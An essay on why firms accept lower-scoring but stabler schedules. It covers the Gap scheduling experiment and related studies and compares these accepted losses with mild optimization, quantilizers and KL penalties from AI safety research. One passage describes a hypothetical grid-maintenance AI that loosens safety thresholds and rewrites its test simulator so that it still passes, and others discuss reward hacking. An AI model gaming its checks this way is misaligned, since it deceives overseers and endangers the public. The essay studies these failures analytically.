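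Timefold recommends phoning people before adding them to an emergency roster, because they may be out of town. It also warns that without good software, managers tend to ask the same helpful colleague every time.

When plans change repeatedly, suppliers may wait longer to buy material, which makes later urgent orders harder to fill. Sengupta, Jonsson and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty regulation and adaptable supply chain planning*, note that unforeseen changes can also undermine confidence in planning and trigger frequent revisions of capacity plans. People have less reason to prepare for a plan they expect to change, so the plan becomes harder to carry out and needs still more revision.

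### The Gap experiment

The Gap experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in the San Francisco and Chicago areas. Nineteen stores adopted new scheduling practices and nine served as controls. The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random. The other three had helped develop the practices and stayed in the treatment group.

Just before the experiment, Gap had introduced two rules in all its US stores. Managers had to publish schedules two weeks ahead, and they could no longer use on-call shifts, which they had been able to cancel a few hours before the start. The treatment stores added five practices:

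- an app that let staff swap shifts and managers offer extra ones;
- standard start and end times for shifts;
- similar days and times for each employee from week to week;
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for a core team;
- extra staff at times when the store seemed to have too few, in 13 of the 19 stores.

Gap's software generated schedules as before, but managers who followed the new practices usually overrode part or all of them. The experiment therefore comes close to testing what happens when people replace an optimizer's plan with a steadier one.

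Schedules became only slightly more stable. Williams and colleagues compared the hours in the published schedules with the hours people worked, and counted differences of 15 minutes or more:

| Shifts that differed from the published schedule | Without the five practices | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Different start | 17% | 18% (not a significant change) |
| Different end | 40% | 34% |
| Any difference | 46% | 41% |

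These figures include changes that employees made themselves, for example by leaving early.

The effect on the business was larger. Williams and colleagues reported that median sales rose by 7% and productivity (sales per hour of labor) by 5%. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, a later analysis by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), put the rise in sales at 3.3% and the fall in labor at 1.8%, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. It compared stores by assigned group, whether or not they followed the practices. The productivity gain is similar in both analyses, but the sales gain is less certain.

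Equitable Growth also reports an estimate of 16.4% from models that account for how far stores followed the practices. Each practice was voluntary, so 5.1% is a better guide to what a company might gain by introducing the whole package. Equitable Growth and Gap both helped fund the research.

A gain of this size can easily outweigh higher labor costs. The participating stores sold an average of $125 of goods per hour of labor. Suppose an hour costs $15 in wages, the store keeps 40% of sales after paying for the goods, and a steadier schedule needs 2% more hours. The extra wages come to $0.30 for each hour in the original schedule, which a $0.75 (0.6%) increase in sales would cover. An optimizer that minimizes wages would rate the steadier schedule 2% worse, even if that schedule made the store more profitable.

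But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from stability. Extra staff at busy times can raise sales even if everyone's schedule is erratic, and a guarantee of 20 hours may improve morale by raising pay. Lu, Du and Peng (2022), in *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity*, point out that the design makes it hard to separate the effects of the practices. The experiment also can't estimate the effects of early publication and the end of on-call shifts, the two rules most relevant to plan stability, because they applied to both groups.

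One likely explanation for the gain is that experienced staff stayed longer. Overall turnover didn't change, but in preliminary results, the employees who left the treatment stores had 10.8 months less experience on average than before. Experienced staff also had the largest reduction in week-to-week variation in hours. Regular shifts may also have reduced lateness. Managers said employees could remember when to leave home and which bus to take.

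Some of the labor saving may have been a loss to workers. In the second quarter of 2016, employees in the treatment stores worked 18.3 hours a week, compared with 19.9 in the control stores, although about half of part-time staff wanted more hours. Equitable Growth attributes the saving to better punctuality, not to cuts in scheduled hours. However, Williams and colleagues found somewhat fewer scheduled hours in weeks when the practices were in force.

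### Regular hours and late changes

Two other studies come closer to isolating the effects of a schedule. Lu and colleagues examined more than 1.2 million purchases processed by 126 cashiers at a local grocer. They measured how many items each cashier scanned per second and how often the cashier worked at the same times of day and on the same days of the week as before. They adjusted for differences between cashiers, checkout terminals, days, hours and workloads.

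| | All cashiers | New hires |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from consistent hours of the day | 0.95% | 3.39% |
| Gain from consistent days of the week | 1.63% | 7.93% |

The grocer did not assign schedules at random, so another difference could still explain part of the gain. For example, managers may give regular shifts to people whose work is about to improve. The results also concern regularity, which differs from plan stability. An irregular schedule can be stable if the employer announces it early and never changes it.

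The large gains for new hires suggest that stores may be giving regular shifts to the wrong people. Managers often use these shifts to reward long service, as Gap's managers seem to have done. An optimizer that models everyone's working speed as constant would calculate no benefit from giving a new cashier the same shift each week.

*Call to Duty* (Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou, 2021) examines late schedule changes using about 1.4 million transactions from 25 restaurants of a US chain that published its schedules one week ahead. Managers sometimes gave servers an extra shift at short notice, usually two days, or asked them on the day to stay longer.

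Extra shifts at two days' notice did not reduce customers' average bill, but same-day shift extensions reduced it by 4.4%, probably because servers made less effort to suggest extra or more expensive dishes. Managers tend to extend shifts when business is unexpectedly good, which could hide the reduction, so the researchers used a statistical method designed to remove this effect.

Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*, an account by one of the researchers, reports that the extra shifts averaged six hours and the extensions 2.5. Servers had less to gain from an extension, so pay rather than notice could explain some of the difference between the two. The account also reports that, with two days' notice, bills rose by 4.3% for the best salespeople and fell by 1.9% for the weakest.

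The researchers then built a scheduling model that included the 4.4% loss. In a case study, scheduling more servers in advance and relying less on same-day changes raised expected profit by up to 1%. The model still allowed late changes, because matching staff to customers also has value. Finding the right schedule required including the cost of a late change in the objective, which was almost zero with two days' notice but substantial on the day.

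### When people depart from the plan

Workers and planners don't always follow the software's instructions, so a plan with the best score may never be carried out. If they depart from it because they have information that wasn't in the software, the calculated optimum was not the best plan. Departing from it out of habit, or because the instructions are awkward, may lose the firm money.

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers didn't follow these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some had found a better solution. Others were unable or unwilling to pack so tightly and switched to a larger box, which took extra time.

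The researchers built a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to larger boxes and adjusted its instructions in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. A plan that called for less tightly packed boxes could therefore work better in practice. The result supports the argument for choosing plans that people can follow, although the experiment did not involve preserving an earlier plan.

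Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested the effect of letting merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts override a data-driven tool's decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. This may be because merchants know more than the tool about new products, which have little sales history, and have too much faith in old ones.

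A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation. The experiment included 24 merchants and 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, according to the paper's web appendix.

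The stage at which people intervene may explain some of the contrast. A merchant who corrects a forecast adds information that the algorithm can use to calculate the best response, whereas one who overrides the final decision also replaces that calculation. A planner who knows that a customer is about to cancel should therefore change the demand figure and let the optimizer revise the plan. But the two experiments may differ in other ways, and both concern products in shops, so they don't show whether overriding a revised production schedule or staff roster would improve results.

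### Choosing a plan the factory can carry out

In *The Fifth Column*, DeJans (2026) describes planners who deliberately chose a slightly worse plan. DeJans had introduced optimization at one of the world's largest manufacturers, where dozens of planners had been coordinating production with spreadsheets. The planners objected to the model's first optimal plan because it required a difficult changeover between products, relied on an erratic supplier, and would take away sales volumes promised to a director.

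The team then had the software offer several plans within a few percent of the optimum. The third-best plan had a 0.3% lower margin but avoided the difficult changeover. Planners chose plans they believed the organization could carry out, even when these scored slightly worse.

They also disliked large monthly swings in production. A model that maximized profit moved production between products whenever margins changed, while planners had always smoothed such swings by hand. The team rebuilt the model to maximize profit first and then choose, from the plans with nearly the same profit, the one with the smallest monthly swings. This is a cost tolerance, one of the three formulations described earlier. However, it reduces changes from one month to the next within a single plan, without necessarily keeping each new plan close to the last.

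Planners trusted the system more when they could see why it rejected a plan. At one meeting, they wanted at least 600 units of a popular product from a plant with a capacity of 1,000, but their rules limited each product to 40% of the plant's output. The software identified these three requirements as incompatible. A planner then offered to ask whether customers could wait until the following month, whereas under the old process somebody would have quietly adjusted a forecast to make the numbers fit.

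DeJans reports that over two years, the system released capacity for more than 40,000 extra units a year and increased profit by nearly $400 million, but these gains came from replacing the spreadsheets, not from choosing the stabler plans. The evidence is one practitioner's account of an anonymous company, with no control group, and DeJans works for Gurobi, which sells optimization software. The 0.3% shows that planners could choose a stabler plan while giving up little. It doesn't show how much they gave up in total or what the changeover would have cost.

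### Laws that charge for late changes

In some places, predictive-scheduling laws, also called fair-workweek laws, require certain employers to publish schedules in advance and pay affected workers extra for late changes. In the terms used earlier, the law, rather than the employer, sets the change penalty, which applies from the start of the notice period.

An optimizer can include this payment in the objective as an ordinary cost. If a late change would save less than the payment, keeping the published shift is the cheapest choice. But a fixed payment may be too little to compensate a parent who has paid for childcare, and more than enough for a student who wanted the evening off.

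Brookings lists laws in Oregon and in cities including Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Seattle. New York City requires 72 hours' notice for retail workers. Oregon first required one week and later 14 days, as most of the other cities do. Arkansas, Georgia, Iowa and Tennessee prohibit local governments from passing such laws.

San Francisco's rules took effect in October 2015. According to Williams and colleagues, they require two weeks' notice, extra pay for schedule changes, and a good-faith estimate of each employee's schedule. Employers must also offer additional hours to existing part-time staff before hiring anyone new.

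Employers object that they need to adjust staffing when customers or employees don't turn up as expected, and that losing this flexibility could lead to job losses. Brookings suggests shortening the required notice from two weeks to a few days, because extra shifts at two days' notice did not hurt sales overall in the restaurant study. But that study didn't measure what servers gave up at home, so a law meant to protect workers' private lives may need a longer notice period than one meant to maximize restaurant sales.

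Experience at Gap suggests that a large retailer can publish schedules two weeks ahead. Managers were apprehensive at first, but they published nearly 90% of schedules at least that early during the first three quarters of 2016. Gap nevertheless shortened the period to ten days when the experiment ended. Even with two weeks' notice in every store, more than 40% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes earlier or later than published.

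The productivity gains in the Gap experiment can't be used to estimate the effect of laws like San Francisco's. That law applied to only three treatment stores and two control stores, and company policy already required all the stores to give the same notice.

### What a stable plan can hide

Critics can reasonably argue that most of these studies start from schedules that were too unstable, and that a firm can also be too stable. Williams and colleagues themselves expect a "sweet spot" between too much and too little variation, and leave finding it to others.

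Keeping a plan stable can preserve its mistakes. DeJans watched a supply planner spend 45 minutes making a plan meet a minimum order that had expired six months earlier. The planner had been in trouble over that supplier before and didn't want to risk it again. Another minimum, agreed three years earlier under different demand, was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars every planning cycle. Both would have seemed like welcome stability to anyone who looked only at how little the plan changed. The losses on mature products at the car-parts retailer also suggest that experience can turn into habit.

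A stable plan can also hide a poor forecast. Suppose a factory plans to make 100 units a week and freezes the plan for four weeks, but demand turns out to be 90. After four weeks, it has 40 surplus units and a perfect stability score. If it had revised the plan every week, the repeated cuts would have shown sooner that the forecast was too high. Judging planners by how rarely their plans change gives them a reason not to report such errors.

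A rule that keeps one group's schedule stable may also move the disruption to somebody else. When a delivery at Gap had to be unpacked overnight, one manager didn't want to ask the staff to come in at 2 a.m. and did the work alone, so the published roster stayed the same.

In such cases, it may be better to remove the cause of the changes. At Gap, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed deliveries, promotions and visits after the managers had published their schedules. Rules for store managers could limit how much these changes affected employees, but headquarters could have avoided some of the changes.

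Sengupta and colleagues go further and argue that the traditional aim of restoring stability limits a company's ability to adapt. They point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when firms with rigid planning systems struggled and those with more adaptable ones did better. They argue that planners should also look for opportunities in unexpected events, and that planners who treat every departure from the plan as a problem to correct will miss them. For example, a factory that returns to its old schedule after losing a supplier may never find out that another product would now be more profitable.

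Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test whether firms with less stable plans perform better. They also cite research that recommends revising plans only as often as the organization can act on the changes, to avoid wasted effort. A company can be adaptable by keeping spare capacity and several suppliers, without sending its staff a new schedule every day.

A planner cannot tell from the plan whether a protection is useful or outdated, because both kinds appear as something the optimizer may not change. DeJans let the model break each protected rule for a penalty, which showed planners how much profit the rule was costing them. The manager responsible for the three-year-old minimum order had not known what it cost, and removed it the same afternoon.

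## What the accepted losses show about mild optimization

Planners often accept a worse score because the score leaves something out. AI safety researchers worry that the scores AI systems optimize also leave things out, and some propose mild optimization, which means settling for a good enough score. The main practical objection is that this reduces performance. Scheduling seems to offer encouraging evidence against that objection, because firms already accept worse scores, often without losing much, though their reasons may have little to do with mild optimization.

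### How a useful score leads to a bad choice

A measured objective is a proxy for what people want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes improve the score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

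This can happen even if the score is right most of the time. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), an AI system gives one of three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score correctly ranks A above B, and C is rare, so anyone who checked typical answers would find the score useful. But C has the highest score, because the score also rewards a feature unrelated to quality. A system that maximizes the score always answers C, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

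Maximizing is safe if the score is nearly right for every possible choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the score is never wrong by more than ε, the highest-scoring choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. A factory whose cost estimates are within 20 of the true cost for every workable plan can therefore lose at most 40 by choosing the plan with the lowest estimate. But planners can check their estimates only against plans they have used, and the paper points out that errors that are small in tested cases may be much larger in the cases that optimization selects.

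### Taylor's quantilizer

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that chooses at random among fairly good actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarizes the method. It has four steps:

1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do in the situation, weighted by how likely they are to do it.
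2. Rank the actions by their expected score.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the distribution, for example the top 10%.
4. Pick an action at random from that fraction, in proportion to the original probabilities.

If γ(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer picks it with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score leaves out, which is zero or more. Then

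expected harm ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

The sum is the expected harm of choosing from the trusted distribution. Choosing from only the top 10% can multiply that harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

Applied to the three answers, the method gives these results:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of answer C | Average true quality |
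|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trusted distribution) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection is best here. Keeping half of the distribution eliminates answer B and only doubles the chance of C. Keeping 2% or less is the same as maximizing.

A quantilizer is stricter than a satisficer, which accepts any action that scores above a threshold, even an extreme one. MIRI notes that a satisficer might even build a maximizer to do its work, whereas a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if that would be bizarre under the trusted distribution.

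The guarantee is also useful only if ordinary actions rarely cause harm. If human planners' schedules lead to a serious delay on 5% of days, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have one on 50% of days without exceeding its bound. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions, as a planner who re-optimizes every week does. Suppose a harm occurs only after a particular choice in each of three successive weeks. With q = 0.1, each choice can become 10 times as likely, so the harm can become 1,000 times as likely.

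Somebody also has to supply the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a large heap of apples with only one rotten, where a random pick is very likely safe. The paper leaves open where such distributions come from.

### The cost of safety in verified AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Their approach requires a model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. Performance losses are a central concern for them, and they warn that safety measures with a high "safety tax" give developers a reason to cut corners. Much of the work of verification goes into methods and specifications that later systems can reuse, but a plan that is 2% worse loses that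 2% every time someone carries it out.

Goodhart's law also applies to safety specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system optimizes strongly. They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, to reduce the pressure to optimize. A rule that a ward must have enough nurses with at least 99% probability meets this requirement, and a system that reaches 99% has no reason to raise the probability further. A rule to make staffing as safe as possible sets no level at which the system can stop optimizing.

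However, the system may optimize something else within the specification. In one of their examples, an AI system allocates a data center's computing capacity optimally within economic, legal and security constraints. If the specification omits a danger, a thorough search for efficiency can still produce a plan that exposes people to it.

The best-known program of this kind is Safeguarded AI, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA (2025), the program dropped a machine-learning phase because its director expected general AI progress to provide many of the necessary capabilities. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the program had moved the £18 million for that phase to tools for mathematical modeling and verification. The original thesis also included the hope of a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".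 Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the program is starting with cybersecurity instead. Possible later applications include dispatching energy, planning fleets, managing inventory and scheduling construction, so the firms that decide whether to accept a verified but slightly worse plan may be the ones that now decide how much to give up for stability.

Quantilizers have been less well received. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that satisficers and quantilizers would have "a significant performance cost" because they restrict a system's planning in every situation. It says they are unlikely to be worth this loss, and that most methods of limited optimization remain untested in the most advanced AI systems.

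Related methods are common in language models, though. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its earlier version during training. Marklund and colleagues study a penalty of this type, in which the system maximizes

λ · (average score) − KL(P, P₀).

Here P₀ is the starting distribution of actions, P is the new one, and KL measures how far apart they are. This is the AI counterpart of a change penalty, except that a higher λ means more optimization. In the three-answer example, a λ of 10 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.82, while a λ of 300 lowers it to 0.43.

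Marklund and colleagues call the general pattern "Goldilocks' Law". Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed, flawed score causes a catastrophe, but limited optimization of a suitable proxy can improve on the starting point, even if the proxy contains very little information about what people want. The theorem shows that a good λ exists but does not provide a way to find it. Marklund and colleagues also warn that limiting a system's capabilities limits the value it can produce.

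Another common method is to draw n answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than n times as likely, so the harm guarantee is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "hacking threshold" for this method, beyond which further selection makes the true result worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reducing optimization pressure doesn't repair an unreliable score, and recommends both limiting how far the system moves and improving the score.

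### What scheduling seems to show

Scheduling may offer some encouragement about mild optimization. Many firms have optimizers that can find the best-scoring plan but choose another plan because people can follow it more easily. The measured loss is often a few percent or less. If safety required no greater loss, developers and their customers might accept it too.

The measured loss can overstate what firms give up. Suppose a factory has 100 workable plans that would each cost exactly 1,000 in practice. Its software estimates each plan's cost with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10. The optimizer selects the plan with the lowest estimate, which will be about 975 on average. If the estimate for the baseline plan is 1,000, keeping it looks like a loss of 2.6%, but the true loss is zero because the difference comes entirely from estimation error.

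This is a mild version of the problem that worries AI safety researchers. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear one after another as optimization power increases. The first is selecting an option because an error makes it look better than it is. At higher levels, a system reaches extreme situations where the score no longer tracks what people want, or something manipulates the score deliberately. A production scheduler can pick a plan with an underestimated cost, but it cannot rewrite the cost estimates the way the imagined grid system rewrote its simulator. Experience with schedulers is therefore weak evidence about what happens when much more capable systems optimize.

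### A fuller objective

The strongest reason to doubt the inference is that firms may be optimizing as hard as they can, but for a better objective. A firm that adds a penalty for new setups, as Carlson, Jucker and Kropp did, scores lower on the old objective but still fully optimizes the new one. It has corrected a known mistake in the objective, whereas mild optimization is meant to protect against mistakes that nobody has identified.

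Published cases may also overrepresent firms that lose little by keeping plans stable. Suppose stable plans would cause a 1% loss at ten firms and a 10% loss at another ten. If only the first ten adopt them, a survey of users will find an average loss of 1%, although the average across all 20 firms would be 5.5%. Software companies and consultants also have more reason to publicize successes than cases in which a client found stability too expensive. The larger losses in simulated delivery routes suggest that some operations would lose more than the published cases show.

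Firms also have a stronger incentive to pay for stability than for safety. A store manager who changes the roster at the last minute hears complaints the same day. The harms that concern AI safety researchers may be rare, delayed or borne by people outside the firm, so a company that accepts a 2% loss to keep its schedule stable might refuse the same loss to avoid them.

### A deviation bound is not a quantilizer

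Within a deviation bound, the optimizer still picks the best-scoring plan. If the model has an error there, the optimizer can exploit it.

Suppose a hospital allows one change to its roster, out of 1,000 possible changes. One of these would assign an intensive care shift to a nurse whom the database wrongly lists as qualified. It appears to save more than any other change, but it would cause harm worth 5,000. An optimizer limited to one change would make it every time. Suppose also that the hospital trusts the changes its head nurses usually make, and that they would choose this one once in 1,000 times, for an expected harm of 5. A quantilizer based on their choices, with q = 0.1, would choose it once in 100 times, for an expected harm of 50.

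*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example of the same problem in AI. From a starting true reward of 0.31, a tightly limited method optimizing one flawed score ends at 0.60, while a more flexible method peaks at 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 under stronger optimization. But the limit helps only when the serious errors are outside it. With another flawed score, whose error lies close to the starting system, the limited method at one setting reaches a score of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04.

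The two approaches differ in these ways:

| | Deviation bound | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| What planners trust | One baseline plan | A distribution of plans or actions |
| What it limits | The number or size of changes | How much more likely any choice becomes |
| How it chooses | Best score within the bound | At random from the best-scoring fraction |
| What it guarantees | No more than the permitted change | Expected harm at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution |
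| A tempting error near the baseline plan | The optimizer may choose it every time | It becomes at most 1/q times as likely |
| Stability between runs | Within the bound | None guaranteed |

Planners can use a deviation bound to calculate a limit on harm if they know the most harm a single change can do. If no change to a restaurant roster can cause more than 200 units of harm, and the changes don't make one another worse, ten changes can cause at most 2,000. Assuming such a limit for each change is reasonable for waiters' shifts but not for the safety thresholds of an electricity grid, where one change could be catastrophic.

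A quantilizer, however, could make a roster very unstable. If 100 rosters are equally likely under the trusted distribution and q is 0.1, the software picks one of the best ten at random. Two runs on the same data would give the same roster only 10% of the time. A hospital could avoid this by building the trusted distribution entirely from small changes to the published roster, which would limit both disruption and expected harm. The scheduling methods described so far don't do this. Some, such as NASA's GERRY, make random moves, but only to search more widely for a good plan.

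Stopping the solver early does not turn it into a quantilizer either. A plan within 1% of the optimum may still owe its good score to an error. The search can also make the solver certain to return a very unusual plan.

The small losses in scheduling therefore don't show what a quantilizer would cost. Take the earlier example of a plan with 50 independent choices, where each second-best option adds 0.1% to the lowest cost. Billions of plans are within 1% of the best, but they make up only about one in 84,000 of all possible plans. If the trusted distribution gives every plan the same probability, a quantilizer performs as follows:

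| Fraction kept (q) | Average loss compared with the best plan | Harm multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.6% | 100 |
| About 1/84,000 | Just under 1% | 84,000 |

A firm that can accept a loss of 1.9% gets a meaningful guarantee, but lowering the accepted loss to 1% makes the guarantee almost worthless. Experienced planners would choose the better option more than half the time, so a distribution based on their plans would do better than this one. Losses are also unusually limited in this example, since the worst plan costs only 5% more than the best. Where bad plans can cost twice as much as good ones, sampling could be far more expensive.

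### When machines carry out the plan

Firms can have reasons to keep plans stable even when machines do the work, so people's difficulty in following new plans is not the only reason for stability. For the 2012 ROADEF/EURO challenge, an optimization contest, Google set the problem of improving the use of a group of computers by moving processes between them. In the official statement, published by ROADEF, the French operations research society, moves carry a penalty and must respect hard constraints such as each machine's capacity.

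Timefold's *Machine reassignment (Google ROADEF 2012)* lists three types of move cost: one that depends on the process, one on the service it belongs to, and one on the pair of machines it moves between. Some resources also count on both machines during a move. Suppose two machines have 100 units of storage each, and each runs a process that needs 60. Swapping the processes would require 120 units on each machine during the swap, so the contest's rules forbid it, even though both machines would have enough room afterward. Two waiters trading shifts don't face this restriction, because neither has to work both shifts.

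The contest counted these costs in an ordinary objective. *MILP for the Multi-objective VM Reassignment Problem* (2021) reports that entrants competed to minimize a single weighted sum of all the costs, which gave them a reason to avoid needless moves but not to optimize mildly. The study instead treats migration, reliability and electricity as separate objectives, so that a data center's operator can compare compromises among them. Neither approach deliberately accepts a worse total to guard against an unknown error.

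In power generation, a change cost can easily look like an accepted loss. Suppose a plant that is already running can supply 100 megawatts at a fuel cost of 50 per megawatt-hour. A second plant could supply the same power at 48 per megawatt-hour, but starting it costs 1,000. Over four hours, fuel would cost 20,000 at the running plant and 19,200 at the second. If we count only fuel, the operator seems to accept a 4.2% loss by staying with the running plant. But switching would cost 20,200 once the start-up cost is included, so staying is cheaper.

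Changing plans causes similar losses in robotic warehouses. A robot carrying a shelf has to put it down before it can fetch another, which wastes travel and time. But if the robot hasn't set off yet, the software can reassign it ten times in a second with almost no loss, whereas a human worker would probably stop reading instructions that changed that often.

This suggests that part of the tolerance is specific to people. Moving a running process, starting a power plant and turning a robot around all change the physical state of the operation, and they take time or resources whoever carries them out. Changing an instruction that nobody has acted on yet creates almost no extra work for a machine, but a nurse whose roster changes for next week has to notice the change, remember it and perhaps rearrange childcare. If the hospital then restores the original shift, the nurse has to deal with a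 second change, while a server that never began its move is unaffected. People also lose trust in a plan that keeps changing.

The boundary between scheduling people and scheduling machines isn't perfectly sharp. A power plant has a crew and fuel suppliers who prepare for its schedule, and a machine may already have started cutting material for an order that a customer wants to cancel. In both cases, a late change wastes preparation. Changing a roster also affects people's attention, private commitments and trust, which is why rosters need to be stable weeks before anyone starts work.

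### How to tell the two explanations apart

Researchers can always explain a firm's preference for a lower-scoring plan by supposing that the firm has a fuller objective than the one being scored. If no ordinary cost fits, they can say that the firm penalizes unfamiliar plans. To avoid explaining every choice after the fact, they would have to write down the fuller objective before using it to predict new choices.

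In the earlier pricing example, the manager's choices implied a charge of 37.50 to 62.50 per change. Suppose the software now offers a plan that saves 400 with four similar changes, or 100 per change. If the fuller objective is right, the manager should accept the plan. A refusal would mean that the price was wrong, that the plan had another cost or that the manager distrusted the calculated saving. Researchers could ask why the manager refused, check the answer, add any real cost to the objective and try again with new plans. If the refusals disappeared, the manager had been optimizing a fuller objective.

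A cleaner test would use plans that nobody has seen yet, so there is no baseline plan to protect. Planners would choose between two draft rosters that are equally fair and easy to carry out. One would resemble past rosters, and the other would score 2% better but have an unusual pattern. If planners consistently chose the familiar roster, even after checks found no hidden problems with the other, this would suggest that they give up score to protect themselves from errors they can't identify. To rule out habit, researchers could vary the model's reliability. Cautious planners should accept the unusual roster more often when the model has a good record, while the record would make little difference to planners acting from habit.

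The same test could be run on servers, where people don't have to carry out the plan. Engineers would first make the optimizer account for every known drawback of moving a process, then see how many moves it recommends. If they still allowed only a small share of those moves, or chose at random among good plans to avoid relying on one calculation, they would be limiting optimization for its own sake. If they accepted the full recommendation, there would be no remaining tolerance for worse plans that mild optimization could explain.

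The existing evidence fits the fuller-objective explanation better. DeJans's planners had specific reasons for rejecting the top-scoring plan, and the restaurant researchers improved their schedules by adding a missing cost and optimizing again. Neither case tested whether people would still accept a lower-scoring plan after the objective included everything they could name.
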